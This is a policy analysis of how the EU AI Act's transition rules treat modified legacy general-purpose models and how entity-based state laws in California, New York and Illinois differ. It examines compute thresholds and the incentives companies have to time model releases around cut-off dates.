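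The AI Act does not specify how much a model can change before it counts as a new one. Article 111(3) has no clause on changes to a model. Under recital 97, modification or fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) can turn a model into a new one, but the recital sets no threshold. The Commission proposed one answer in April 2025 and adopted a very different one in July.

### The April 2025 proposal

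The Commission opened a public consultation on 22 April 2025 with a working document, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*. The document separated "distinct models" from "model versions". A company had a distinct model if it carried out another large pre-training run, or if it trained an existing model further using more than a third of the compute threshold for the duties in question. Anything else the company based on the same pre-training run was a version.

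The office set a separate limit for each group of duties, at about a third of the compute threshold for that group. At the time, it planned to treat models above 10^22 FLOP as general-purpose models, so the limit for the ordinary duties, such as documentation, was about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. The threshold for the systemic-risk duties was 10^25 FLOP, so their limit was about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If a developer had added 10^24 FLOP to a very large model, the result would have counted as a distinct model for documentation but only as a new version for risk assessment.

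The AI Office did not say what this meant for legacy models. But the 2027 deadline fairly clearly does not cover a distinct model that a company first releases in 2026, because that model was not on the market before 2 August 2025.

The lower limit would have made legacy status easy to lose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, roughly estimates that Meta used 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP to fine-tune its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters. That is only about 1% of the compute for pre-training, but a hundred times the April limit for the ordinary duties. The provider of a legacy model of that size would therefore have lost the later deadline for documentation, copyright and the training summary after a routine update.

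A fixed limit has this effect because the same update takes more compute on a larger model. Training on 100 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP for a model with 10 billion parameters and 6 × 10^23 FLOP for one with a trillion.

### The July 2025 guidelines

In its guidelines, the European Commission dropped the one-third limit for the original provider. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider, or by someone acting for it, belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release and however much compute it uses. The Commission adds that Article 111(3) covers legacy models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A provider can therefore train a legacy model much further in 2026 and keep the 2027 deadline.

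The sentence about the lifecycle was new. In April the AI Office had already offered relief from retraining, in much the same words the Commission used in July, but it had not said that a legacy model keeps its deadline through later changes.

The Commission defined a model so broadly because developers work in repeated, overlapping steps, which makes it hard to say where one model ends and the next begins. It needed the idea of a lifecycle because, under the Act's preamble, providers of systemic-risk models should keep assessing the risks for as long as the model exists. If a provider already has duties for a model, the definition changes little, since the provider updates one set of documents instead of drawing up another. For a legacy model, however, it determines whether the provider has any duties before August 2027, a difference the Commission did not discuss.

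Different rules apply to a downstream modifier, who trains or alters a model further but is neither the original provider nor acting for it. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third test as an indicative sign of such a change. A modification meets the test if it takes more than a third of the original model's training compute, so the limit scales with model size.

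If the outsider cannot know or estimate how much compute the original took, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original is a systemic-risk model and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise.

An outsider that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. Its copyright policy and training summary also need to cover only those changes and that data. But if the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too, and the outsider must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

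### Three updates under both sets of rules

Assume Heron took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Wren, another company's legacy model, took 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so it was below the systemic-risk threshold when it went on sale. All the updates in the table are in 2026.

| Further training | April 2025 proposal | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Heron's developer adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP | New model; duties from release | Same model; 2027 deadline |
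| An outsider adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP to Heron | Outsider becomes a provider; duties from release | Outsider becomes a provider; duties from release |
| An outsider adds 5 × 10^24 FLOP to Heron | Outsider becomes a provider; duties from release | No new provider, if the outsider can find out or estimate Heron's compute |
| Wren's developer adds 4 × 10^24 FLOP | New systemic-risk model; duties from release | Same model, now with systemic risk; 2027 deadline |

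Heron's developer adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about six times the April limit for systemic-risk duties. Under the July guidelines, the amount added makes no difference, so the model keeps its 2027 deadline even though two-fifths of its new total of 5 × 10^25 FLOP comes from 2026.

An outsider that gives Heron the same extra training must notify the Commission and assess the risks when it releases its model. The outsider's limit is a third of Heron's original compute, or 10^25 FLOP, and it has used twice that. (If it had started from the updated Heron, the limit would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which it would also have exceeded.) Heron's own developer can sell an equally altered model for months without doing either, even though it knows the model better and probably has more staff for the job.

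The smaller modification of 5 × 10^24 FLOP exceeds the April limit of about 3.3 × 10^24 but not the July limit of 10^25. The outsider therefore has no new duties under the guidelines if it can learn or estimate Heron's training compute. If it can't, the limit falls to a third of 10^25 FLOP, the same as in April, and the outsider becomes a provider. So two companies could make identical changes to Heron and have different duties because only one could work out how much compute Heron's original training used.

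Wren's extra 4 × 10^24 FLOP brings its total to 1.2 × 10^25, so in 2026 it becomes a systemic-risk model for the first time. In April, the AI Office would have treated it as a distinct model and applied all the duties at release. A provider would normally have to notify the Commission, but Article 111(3) postpones every obligation for a legacy model, presumably including notification. Wren's developer could sell a new systemic-risk model until August 2027 without the required risk assessment. Reliance is a poor justification for this delay, because no customer was using a Wren of this size before the cut-off date.

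The AI Office had also proposed that outsiders who modify a model below the threshold become providers of a systemic-risk model if the combined compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP and they knew or should have known the original's compute. The July guidelines contain no such rule. An outsider could add 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to the original Wren, just under a third of Wren's compute, and bring the total to 1.05 × 10^25. The outsider would not be a provider, and Wren's developer would have had no part in the added training. The same gap exists for any original between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission could argue that the one-third test is only indicative and that the change in systemic risk was significant.

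### The training history matters more than the name

Under the July guidelines, the status of a new release depends on which pre-training run it descends from. Osprey, which had its own large pre-training run in 2026, is a new model even if its developer sells it as "Heron 1.5". The developer could also give Heron much more training and rename it "Kestrel", and it would still be a legacy model.

These two cases are easy to confuse because in both a company sells a model much better than its 2025 product under that product's deadline. Calling Osprey "Heron 1.5" to claim that deadline is false relabelling, because the company misstates how it built the model. Training Heron heavily is lawful as the Commission reads the Act. Critics may think the result unfair, but the developer could openly explain the model's whole history to the AI Office.

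If a developer falsely presents a new model as an update, there should be evidence. A large pre-training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, unlike a few days of fine-tuning. Osprey may also have a different architecture or parameter count from Heron, although developers can change the size of an existing model too. Erben and colleagues suggest several checks on developers' reported compute, which would also help expose relabelling. A regulator can compare an estimate based on chips with one based on parameters and data, ask cloud companies for usage records, protect whistleblowers, and look more closely at models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. Erben and colleagues caution that regulators may lack the legal authority to get records from cloud companies. However, the AI Office can ask the provider itself, and the Commission can fine a provider that gives a misleading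 answer to a formal request.

The harder disputes will be about what counts as a large pre-training run. The European Commission defines it as the "foundational training run" that builds the model's general capabilities using a large amount of data, but it sets no minimum amount of compute. Suppose Heron's developer uses its extra 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train the model on trillions of tokens of new general text. This is "continued pre-training", and it differs from the original run only in starting from a finished model instead of random numbers. The word "foundational" and the rule that all later development belongs to the same model both suggest that Heron remains a legacy model.

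That reading is hard to accept in extreme cases. If the developer added 3 × 10^26 FLOP, ten times the original amount, less than a tenth of the final model's compute would date from before the cut-off. The Commission could reasonably call the later run foundational, but it has not said at what point it would.

One pre-training run can also produce several products. If Heron's developer uses the 2025 run to make a small version, a version for programmers and a version that reasons at length, the guidelines treat all three as stages of one model. A version that first goes on sale in 2026 may have the 2027 deadline because another version was on the market in July 2025.

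The same logic might cover a model that was unfinished on the cut-off date. The Commission treats the stages of development as parts of one model, whose lifecycle begins with the pre-training run. A developer halfway through a run in July 2025 could have sold access to an early snapshot and completed the run in the autumn. If the snapshot was capable enough to count as a general-purpose model and the sale was real, the finished model has a plausible claim to legacy status. The Commission does not discuss this case, and it might argue that most of the foundational run came after the sale.

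### Distillation, merged weights and uncertain bases

A model's history is harder to trace when it has more than one ancestor, as can happen with distillation. If Heron's developer makes a small "student" model by cutting down Heron's own parameters and training them on Heron's answers, the student descends from the 2025 run and should share its status. If the developer instead gives the student its own large pre-training run first, the student is a new model. A student that starts from random parameters and learns only from Heron's output falls between these cases. The European Commission names distillation as one reason for defining a model broadly, which supports the developer's claim that such a student shares Heron's status, but it doesn't say whether learning from a model is enough to make the student part of that model's lifecycle.

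A developer can also use a new model to train an old one. Suppose the developer finishes Osprey in 2026, keeps it in-house, and trains Heron to imitate it. Heron's parameters still derive from the 2025 run, so the improved Heron counts as the same model under the guidelines. The compute used to train Osprey doesn't count towards Heron's total. The developer could then offer customers much of Osprey's ability under Heron's deadline. The main obstacle is that Osprey might itself need to comply, if its in-house use counts as placing it on the market.

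Some developers merge two or more models by averaging their parameters. The Commission adds up the training compute of everything that went into the merger, so two separately trained models of 6 × 10^24 FLOP each produce one of 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. Erben and colleagues point out that the merged model's abilities do not grow in proportion to its compute.

The Commission has no equivalent rule for legacy status. Merging two branches of Heron is straightforward because both come from the same pre-training run. If a developer merges Heron with Osprey, which is new, the result should count as a new model. Otherwise, a developer could mix a little of Heron into every later model and claim the 2027 deadline until it expired.

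The same problem arises when a developer initializes a much larger model with Heron's parameters and then does a full pre-training run. The AI Office's April wording would have made this a distinct model. The July guidelines can be read either way, because the larger model is a later development of Heron but also has its own large pre-training run.

Sometimes nobody outside the company knows which model a new version was built from. A developer may announce the version without revealing whether it retrained the model from scratch, and frequent updates make it harder to tell new models from modified ones, as Erben and colleagues observed of OpenAI's models. An outsider who downloads a model from a public repository may find that it is a merger of several others, some of them undocumented. The outsider then has to guess the original compute for the one-third test or use the fallback limits.

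Many providers let customers fine-tune a model through an API while the parameters stay on the provider's computers, so it can also be unclear which of them modified the model. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who did. On that view, much of this fine-tuning might count as the provider's own work, and a legacy model would keep its status however much compute the customer paid for.

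### How much a model can change without new pre-training

The one-third test and the lifecycle rule both rest on the idea that a model's capabilities come mostly from pre-training. In April 2025, the AI Office still assumed that pre-training made up the "vast majority" of training compute for the most advanced models. The figure of about 1% for fine-tuning Llama 3, a 2024 model, supports this assumption, but it excludes some other kinds of later training.

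DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, shows how quickly the balance can shift. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of its compute went into the later training that taught it to reason step by step before answering. They say they would probably not have predicted this a year earlier. The improvement was large for the compute used, though they caution that one model may not be representative.

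R1's later training used 25% as much compute as pre-training alone (20 divided by 80). An outsider that had bought the base model and carried out the same training would therefore have stayed below the one-third limit. It could have turned an ordinary language model into one of the best reasoning models of its time without becoming the provider of the resulting model.

Smaller amounts of additional compute can also make a difference. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues describe, researchers fine-tuned a model with 1.3 billion parameters on high-quality synthetic data, using about 2% as much compute as the original training. Its score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45% to 68%. But the gain was narrow, and small models still seem to lack larger models' flexibility across subjects, so a better mathematics score alone does not make an updated model a new general-purpose model.

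Lawyers have seen similar effects in practice. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes institutions that quickly changed the capabilities of openly available models by fine-tuning them with modest amounts of data and far less than a third of the original compute. The post names no institutions and gives no measurements, so it is weaker evidence than DeepSeek's figures, but it supports the same conclusion.

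A regulator could instead measure how much the model's behaviour changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), another study for the Commission's research centre, starts from the view that no objective line separates a modified model from a new one. It proposes testing both versions in four broad areas of ability and adding up the differences in their scores. If Heron scored 3, 2, 4 and 3 before an update and 4, 2, 4 and 5 after it, the total difference would be 1 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 3. An update whose total exceeded a chosen limit would count as a new model, or at least meet one of the conditions for being one.

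Adding up the differences would let a regulator keep a running total across updates. If a developer splits a big improvement into five small updates, the five differences add up to the distance between the first version and the last, as long as no ability rises and then falls again. The paper also discusses comparing the two versions' answers to individual questions, which is better at detecting narrow changes but depends heavily on the choice of questions. It leaves the limit itself to policymakers.

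Full testing is slower and more expensive than counting compute, so Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that regulators may want a proxy. But they argue that a judgement based on behaviour should not depend on how the model changed, whether a company altered it before a release or it kept learning on somebody's laptop. By that standard, it is hard to defend giving Heron's developer unlimited further training and an outsider only a third. The European Commission (2025) said the research centre's expert work informed its guidelines, but the guidelines kept compute as the test for outsiders and included no behavioural test for providers.

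### The case for sparing every modified version

*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, which the law firm Simmons & Simmons published on 1 July 2025, before the guidelines came out, gives five reasons for a simpler rule. Under this rule, every modified version of a legacy model would also have the 2027 deadline, whoever makes it and however large the change.

The firm's most developed argument is about legal certainty. It writes that it would be "farcical" for a tweak to a few parameters to trigger duties when the whole original model has none, and that any line between minor and major changes would be arbitrary and hard for users to apply. The firm is right about tweaks, but that only justifies exempting small changes. Its objection to arbitrary lines would apply equally to the 10^25 threshold and the cut-off date. Pacchiardi and colleagues also think the line is a matter of choice, but they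 conclude that somebody has to choose it.

The firm also argues that a modifier cannot properly explain its changes to a model's architecture if no regulatory documentation of the original exists. This is a real difficulty for an outsider working with a legacy model whose provider is waiting until 2027. The guidelines reduce it by requiring the outsider to document only the modification, since the outsider at least knows what data it added. The argument is weaker for the systemic-risk duties, because a company can test a model and secure the computers that hold it without a full account of how somebody else trained it.

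The firm's next concern is the burden on small companies, which depends on the size of the base model. Exceeding the one-third limit for a model trained with 10^23 FLOP takes about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At the speed the Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100 chip in its worked examples, 100 chips would need about eight days, which a small company could afford. For Heron the limit is 10^25 FLOP, and the same 100 chips would need more than six years. The concern is therefore reasonable for modest open models but has little relevance to the largest ones. The Commission expected few modifications to exceed the limit at first.

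Simmons & Simmons predicted that duties for modified models would have a "chilling effect" on innovation, at least in the short term, but gave no evidence of its size. Exempting all modifications would also affect innovation, by giving companies a reason to build on old, undocumented models instead of newer, documented ones.

Finally, the firm warned about private lawsuits. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, but other parties might have sued the maker of a modified model from August 2025, while the original model's provider was protected. This is a real difference in treatment, but any cut-off date creates a similar one between old and new products. How much it matters also depends on what national courts allow claimants to sue for.

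The most serious objection is to the firm's conclusion that all modifications qualify. Under that rule, an outsider could modify a legacy model as much as DeepSeek modified its base model, or far more, and sell the result without the Act's risk assessment until August 2027. The firm's reasons are persuasive for small changes but weaken as the changes grow, and its proposed rule doesn't distinguish between small and large changes.

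The Commission gave most of the requested relief to the companies that needed it least. Original providers, which have the records and usually the money, can modify their models as much as they like without losing the later deadline. Outsiders lose it once they exceed the limit, even though they are the ones mainly affected by missing documentation and small budgets.

### How secure the provider's position is

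Clifford Chance reads the guidelines in broadly the same way, but more cautiously. The firm writes that they "lend weight to an argument" that a provider modifying its own legacy model keeps the 2027 deadline unless it carries out a new large pre-training run. It notes that the April limit no longer seems to apply to the original provider. If an outsider significantly changes a legacy model after 2 August 2025, the firm thinks the duties should apply to the modified model at once. It also warns that the guidelines give only partial answers and that companies should weigh all the available documents before relying on any of them.

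It is unclear whether the outsider has made a new model. The Commission calls it the provider of a "modified" model and seems to avoid calling the model new. The outsider might therefore argue that it has become the provider of an old model, because Article 111(3) covers providers of models that were on the market before the cut-off date and does not require the provider to be the same company as before. This argument is probably wrong, because the modified model was not on the market before August 2025 and the Commission plainly expects the outsider to take on duties for what it changed.

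There is also reason to doubt the original provider's position. Recital 97, under which fine-tuning can produce new models, is not limited to outsiders. Neither is the sentence that the European Commission quotes from the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its "original performance, purpose or type". The Commission uses both passages only to explain when an outsider becomes a provider. But the Court of Justice could apply them to Heron's developer too, and decide that two-thirds more training in 2026 produced a new model.

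If that happened, the developer would have been in breach since it released the update. The Commission would find it awkward to fine a company for following an interpretation the Commission itself had published, but it could insist on compliance from then on. It could also reach the same result without a court by amending the guidelines, which it has said it may do when technology or the market changes. A provider that plans to keep training a legacy model until the summer of 2027 therefore has some reason to prepare the documentation early and to keep records of which pre-training run each version came from.

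## Rules that bind the developer instead of the model

Under the EU's transition rule, a provider's duties depend on when each of its models first went on sale. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, once a company has trained one model above the compute threshold, most of its duties concern how it manages risk in general and cover all its models above the threshold, old or new. Such a company gains little by rushing to release a model before the law takes effect, because the law will apply to the company anyway.

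### The argument for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) defends this approach by comparing drug manufacturers with banks. A regulator can approve drugs one at a time because a manufacturer's later actions rarely make a finished pill riskier. A bank's products can suddenly become dangerous if its internal procedures fail, so American law mostly regulates the bank itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. A developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful algorithm, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or own two models that are fairly safe separately but dangerous together. Rules about individual models can easily miss these risks.

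They would also use spending instead of training compute to decide which companies to regulate. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They prefer spending because compute has become a worse guide to a model's abilities and is getting harder to count. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from September 2024, could outperform many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet it almost certainly fell below a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. To count compute, legislators would have to decide whether to include runs that crashed and restarted, or the compute behind an older model that helped to design the new one. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose whichever counting method kept it below.

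A company can't avoid a spending test by changing a model's release date, though one whose spending is close to $1 billion could delay some purchases until January. The test's main weakness is that it misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider the exemption of small companies an advantage. California's legislators were less comfortable with it and wrote into SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

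The three states compromised by keeping training compute as the test of which companies to regulate but placing most of the duties on the company. It can therefore still be hard to tell whether a company has crossed the threshold for the first time. After that, the exact compute count matters less, because a company with one model at 5 × 10^26 FLOP can't escape the general duties by undercounting the compute used to train its next model.

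### A federal rule for runs already under way

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was an early rule that bound developers instead of models. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days from 30 October 2023 to impose reporting duties on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" the largest models, as quoted in Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023). The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), a study for the state's governor. Companies would have to report, among other things, "any ongoing or planned activities" related to training such models and who possessed the results, according to the law firm Brownstein.

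The order made no exception for runs that had already started. If a company began a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP in September 2023 and expected to finish in February 2024, the run was still an ongoing activity when the 90 days ended on 28 January. Finishing and releasing the model in December would have done little to take the company outside the order, because it would still have possessed the model and would probably have been planning a successor. The government could treat old and new runs alike because it mainly asked for information that companies already had.

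President Trump rescinded the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, so a company that first planned a run above the threshold in February 2025 never had to report it under that order. Postponing a run planned before the rescission would not have avoided the reporting requirement, because the order also covered planned activities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order that again creates a category of advanced models but makes the oversight voluntary.

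### California's SB 53

California's legislature first tried to regulate models directly with a 2024 bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later bill, *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025. Its main duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), so developers had three months to prepare.

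AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text in a database of AI laws, defines a "frontier model" as a general model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" such a model and has used, or intends to use, that much compute. A developer therefore comes under the law when it starts the run, no matter when it releases the model. A run that ended in 2025 also counts. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

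The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. A company whose largest model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and went on sale in November 2025 is below the threshold. If it adds 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, the total becomes 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 applies. If the company intended to reach that total, the law applies from the start of the extra training. Under the EU's lifecycle rule, Wren's developer crossed a threshold in the same way and kept its 2027 deadline.

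Most of the duties are continuous. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The Act defines catastrophic risks as certain risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover the security of unreleased models and the developer's own use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect employees who raise concerns.

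A frontier developer must publish a transparency report each time it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". The report gives basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and explain the extent to which they involved outside evaluators. Anthropic had proposed a similar federal requirement for a document at deployment and an update after any substantial modification.

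SB 53 has no transition clause for older models. Such a clause is less necessary than in the AI Act because none of SB 53's duties concern the data a model was already trained on. The legislature also found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. Anthropic published its compliance plan on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

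According to the digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53*, a separate California law requires documentation of training data for generative AI released since 1 January 2022, with a first deadline of 1 January 2026. The 2022 cut-off date had already passed, so a developer could not avoid the requirement by rushing a product out.

### One release on either side of 1 January 2026

A hypothetical company has $2 billion in revenue in 2025. In December it finishes Condor, its first model above the threshold, trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It can release Condor on 31 December 2025 or wait until 2 January 2026.

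| Duty under SB 53 | Release on 31 December | Release on 2 January |
|---|---|---|
| Framework that covers Condor | From 1 January | From 1 January |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | From 1 January | From 1 January |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | From 1 January | From 1 January |
| Transparency report | Only after a substantial modification | At release |

The company has trained a frontier model by 1 January in both cases, so the general duties start on the same day. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* describes the law as applying to large developers "deploying new or substantially modified frontier models". That description is accurate for the transparency report, but a reader could wrongly conclude that a model from December 2025 is outside the law altogether.

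By releasing early, the company avoids publishing one document, which may matter because outsiders would learn from it what the company's tests found. The company also decides to release Condor a day before the law requires it to follow the framework that is supposed to govern such decisions, and SB 53 does not clearly require it to make the decision again. An early release could therefore still be attractive to a company with worrying test results. But the advantage is much smaller than the Friday model's in the EU, and it ends when the company deploys a substantially modified Condor.

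Relabelling is also less useful. If the company trains a new model and calls it "Condor 1.5", it must still publish a report, because the duty is the same for new models and substantial modifications. To avoid this, it would have to pass the model off as a minor update. SB 53 leaves some room for that, because a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is substantial. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own rule, but the developer can choose a lenient one. A smaller frontier developer need not publish a rule at all, and the Act's civil penalties don't apply to it.

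### New York and Illinois

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that the draft lacked "adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to changes. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, bringing the Act close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The earlier version had covered only models that also cost more than $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). The amendments also moved the start date from 90 days after the Act became law to 1 January 2027, which gave every developer more time, regardless of what it had already released.

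The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same trigger and the same rule for counting compute as California's law. It also adds a duty that clearly covers older models. A large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement naming its owners and contacts. A company that released a model in 2025 and still runs it there in January 2027 is operating it, so it must file. If it does not, the state can fine it $1,000 a day.

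Illinois introduces its duties in stages. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* sets out the dates. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must have filed a disclosure statement like New York's by then. They need a framework from 1 January 2028. Annual independent audits, which neither of the other two states requires, begin on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Because the extra year depends on the duty rather than the model, a developer cannot obtain it by releasing a model early.

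| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Exemption for older models | None | None | None |
| Continuous duties for large developers | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days | The same, with 72 hours for incidents and a disclosure statement | As in New York, plus an annual audit |
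| Duty at each release | Transparency report | Transparency report | Transparency report |

The start date for Illinois's transparency reports is somewhat uncertain. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the expected start of "transparency reporting". But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* includes that date only in the clauses on the framework and the audits, so transparency reports are probably due from 1 January 2027. In that first year, a large developer may have little to summarise under Illinois law, because the summaries cover risk assessments made under a framework that is not yet compulsory.

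Illinois also defines a frontier developer in the present tense, as a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model. A company that finished its only such model in December 2026 and never trained another might argue that the Act does not cover it, even though it still sells the model. The argument would be weaker if the company kept fine-tuning the model. A court might also conclude from the ban on operating a model without a disclosure statement that legislators had existing models in mind. Few companies are likely to make this argument, since a developer that stops training soon falls behind its competitors.

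### What a developer can still gain by timing

A company can release a model without a new state law's transparency report if it does so before the law takes effect, but the benefit of releasing early shrinks as more states pass such laws. For example, a large developer that releases a model across the United States in December 2026 avoids New York's report but must still publish nearly the same information for California.

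A company that has never trained a frontier model can keep its runs below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25 FLOP for example, for as long as it likes, or postpone a larger run until it is ready to comply. The National Law Review advises companies to keep checking whether SB 53 covers them, because later training can push an existing model over the threshold.

Two companies might also divide the training, with one using 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the other then adding the same amount, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26. On the more natural reading of SB 53, neither is a frontier developer, because neither used enough compute itself. New York and Illinois define a "person" to include a group "acting in concert", so a company in those states could not easily avoid the threshold by splitting a run between its own subsidiaries. SB 53 has no such definition, and it adds affiliates together only when measuring revenue.

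The revenue test gives each growing company its own cut-off date. For example, a start-up with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million in 2025 and $900 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in California on 1 January 2027. If it releases another frontier model in December 2026, its transparency report can omit the risk assessments that would be required in January. The start-up must also have a framework ready on 1 January for all its frontier models, because SB 53 has no equivalent of the 90 days that Illinois allows before audits begin.

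A company could instead wait for the threshold to rise. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update SB 53's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects the thresholds to follow the technology but warns that this is not guaranteed. The company would lose sales by holding back a finished model in the meantime, and its general duties, which began with the training run, would still apply. Even if the legislature raised the threshold, those duties would end only if all the company's models fell below the new figure. The companies most likely to benefit are therefore those some way behind the leaders, and the legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening such companies.

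## When an earlier release pays

Companies have more to gain from hurrying under the EU's rules than under the American state laws, because every model released before the EU's cut-off date gets its own later deadline. The argument that such a date rewards rushing has five premises:

1. Legacy status saves the provider something.
2. The saving lasts long enough to matter.
3. The company can move the release to before the date.
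4. Moving it costs less than legacy status saves.
5. The date will hold.

If any of these is false for a particular company, the cut-off date gives it no reason to hurry.

### What legacy status saves

There are few public estimates of what providers of general-purpose models spend on compliance. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), a memo from an AI policy non-profit, put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model, for models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For a €200 million model, that is €140,000 to about €2.7 million. The memo predates the final Act and assumed the toughest requirements then under negotiation. The Future Society also argued for strict rules in the memo, so it had a reason to show that compliance was cheap.

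Even these figures may be too high, because a careful developer tests its models and keeps records of their training whatever the law requires. Legacy status saves such a company only the additional work. The largest developers would probably produce much of the documentation anyway, but it is less clear that they would carry out the systemic-risk duties. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the code of practice gives no cost for these duties but says that they merit "significant investment of time and resources".

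The first premise holds despite the objection, because a saving of 1% of the model's cost may still exceed the cost of launching a few days early. Part of the benefit is also unrelated to staff time. A public summary of the training content could help publishers decide whether to sue, so a company that fears lawsuits may value a two-year delay in publishing it far more than the cost of writing it.

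### How long the saving lasts

Developers often replace a model within a year or so, and this short commercial life can help them avoid more work under the two-year transition period. A provider that withdraws a legacy model before August 2027 presumably never has to document it, while one that keeps selling the model only postpones the work.

The same DeepLearning.AI article cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office that high-risk AI systems, which are subject to different duties, cost about $600,000 upfront and $100,000 a year after that. Suppose a legacy model had the same costs. If the provider sold it for 18 months and then withdrew it, legacy status would save the $600,000 plus $150,000 in annual costs, or $750,000. If the provider sold it for three years, legacy status would save two years of annual costs, or $200,000. Delaying the $600,000 by two years would be worth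 about another $96,000 at 8% interest, for a total of $296,000, well under half of what the shorter-lived model saves.

### Whether the company can move the release

A company halfway through a large pre-training run in July 2025 could not have a finished model by August, because such runs take months. It could have started earlier, since the EU published the Act, including the cut-off date, in July 2024. But for most of the following year, nobody outside the Commission could tell how much legacy status would be worth.

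According to Halford (2025), in *EU AI Act*, the Commission received the final code of practice on 10 July 2025, approved its guidelines on 18 July and published the template for training summaries on 24 July. The guidelines contained the rule that a legacy model keeps its deadline however much its provider trains it later, so the rule appeared only two weeks before the last qualifying day. By then, a company could respond only if its model was nearly finished or it was willing to sell an early version to at least one customer.

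The third premise is therefore true mainly of launches that companies had planned for August or the early autumn.

### A rule for deciding

A company gains by rushing if

m × min(T, L) + F > C

The symbols have these meanings:

- m is the monthly saving, the amount the company avoids spending on compliance in an average month. If the company will withdraw the model before the transition period ends, m includes the one-off work, spread over the model's life.
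- T is the number of months left in the transition period on the day the company had planned to launch. Before that day it would have had no duties anyway.
- L is the model's commercial life, the number of months it stays on sale after the planned launch.
- min(T, L) is the shorter of the two.
- F is the expected value of the fines avoided, the chance of a fine multiplied by its likely size.
- C is the cost of advancing the release, after subtracting any profit from the extra weeks of sales.

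C is normally above zero, because a company that could have made more money by launching earlier would have planned to do so. C includes overtime, sales lost because the model is less polished, and the greater risk that something goes wrong.

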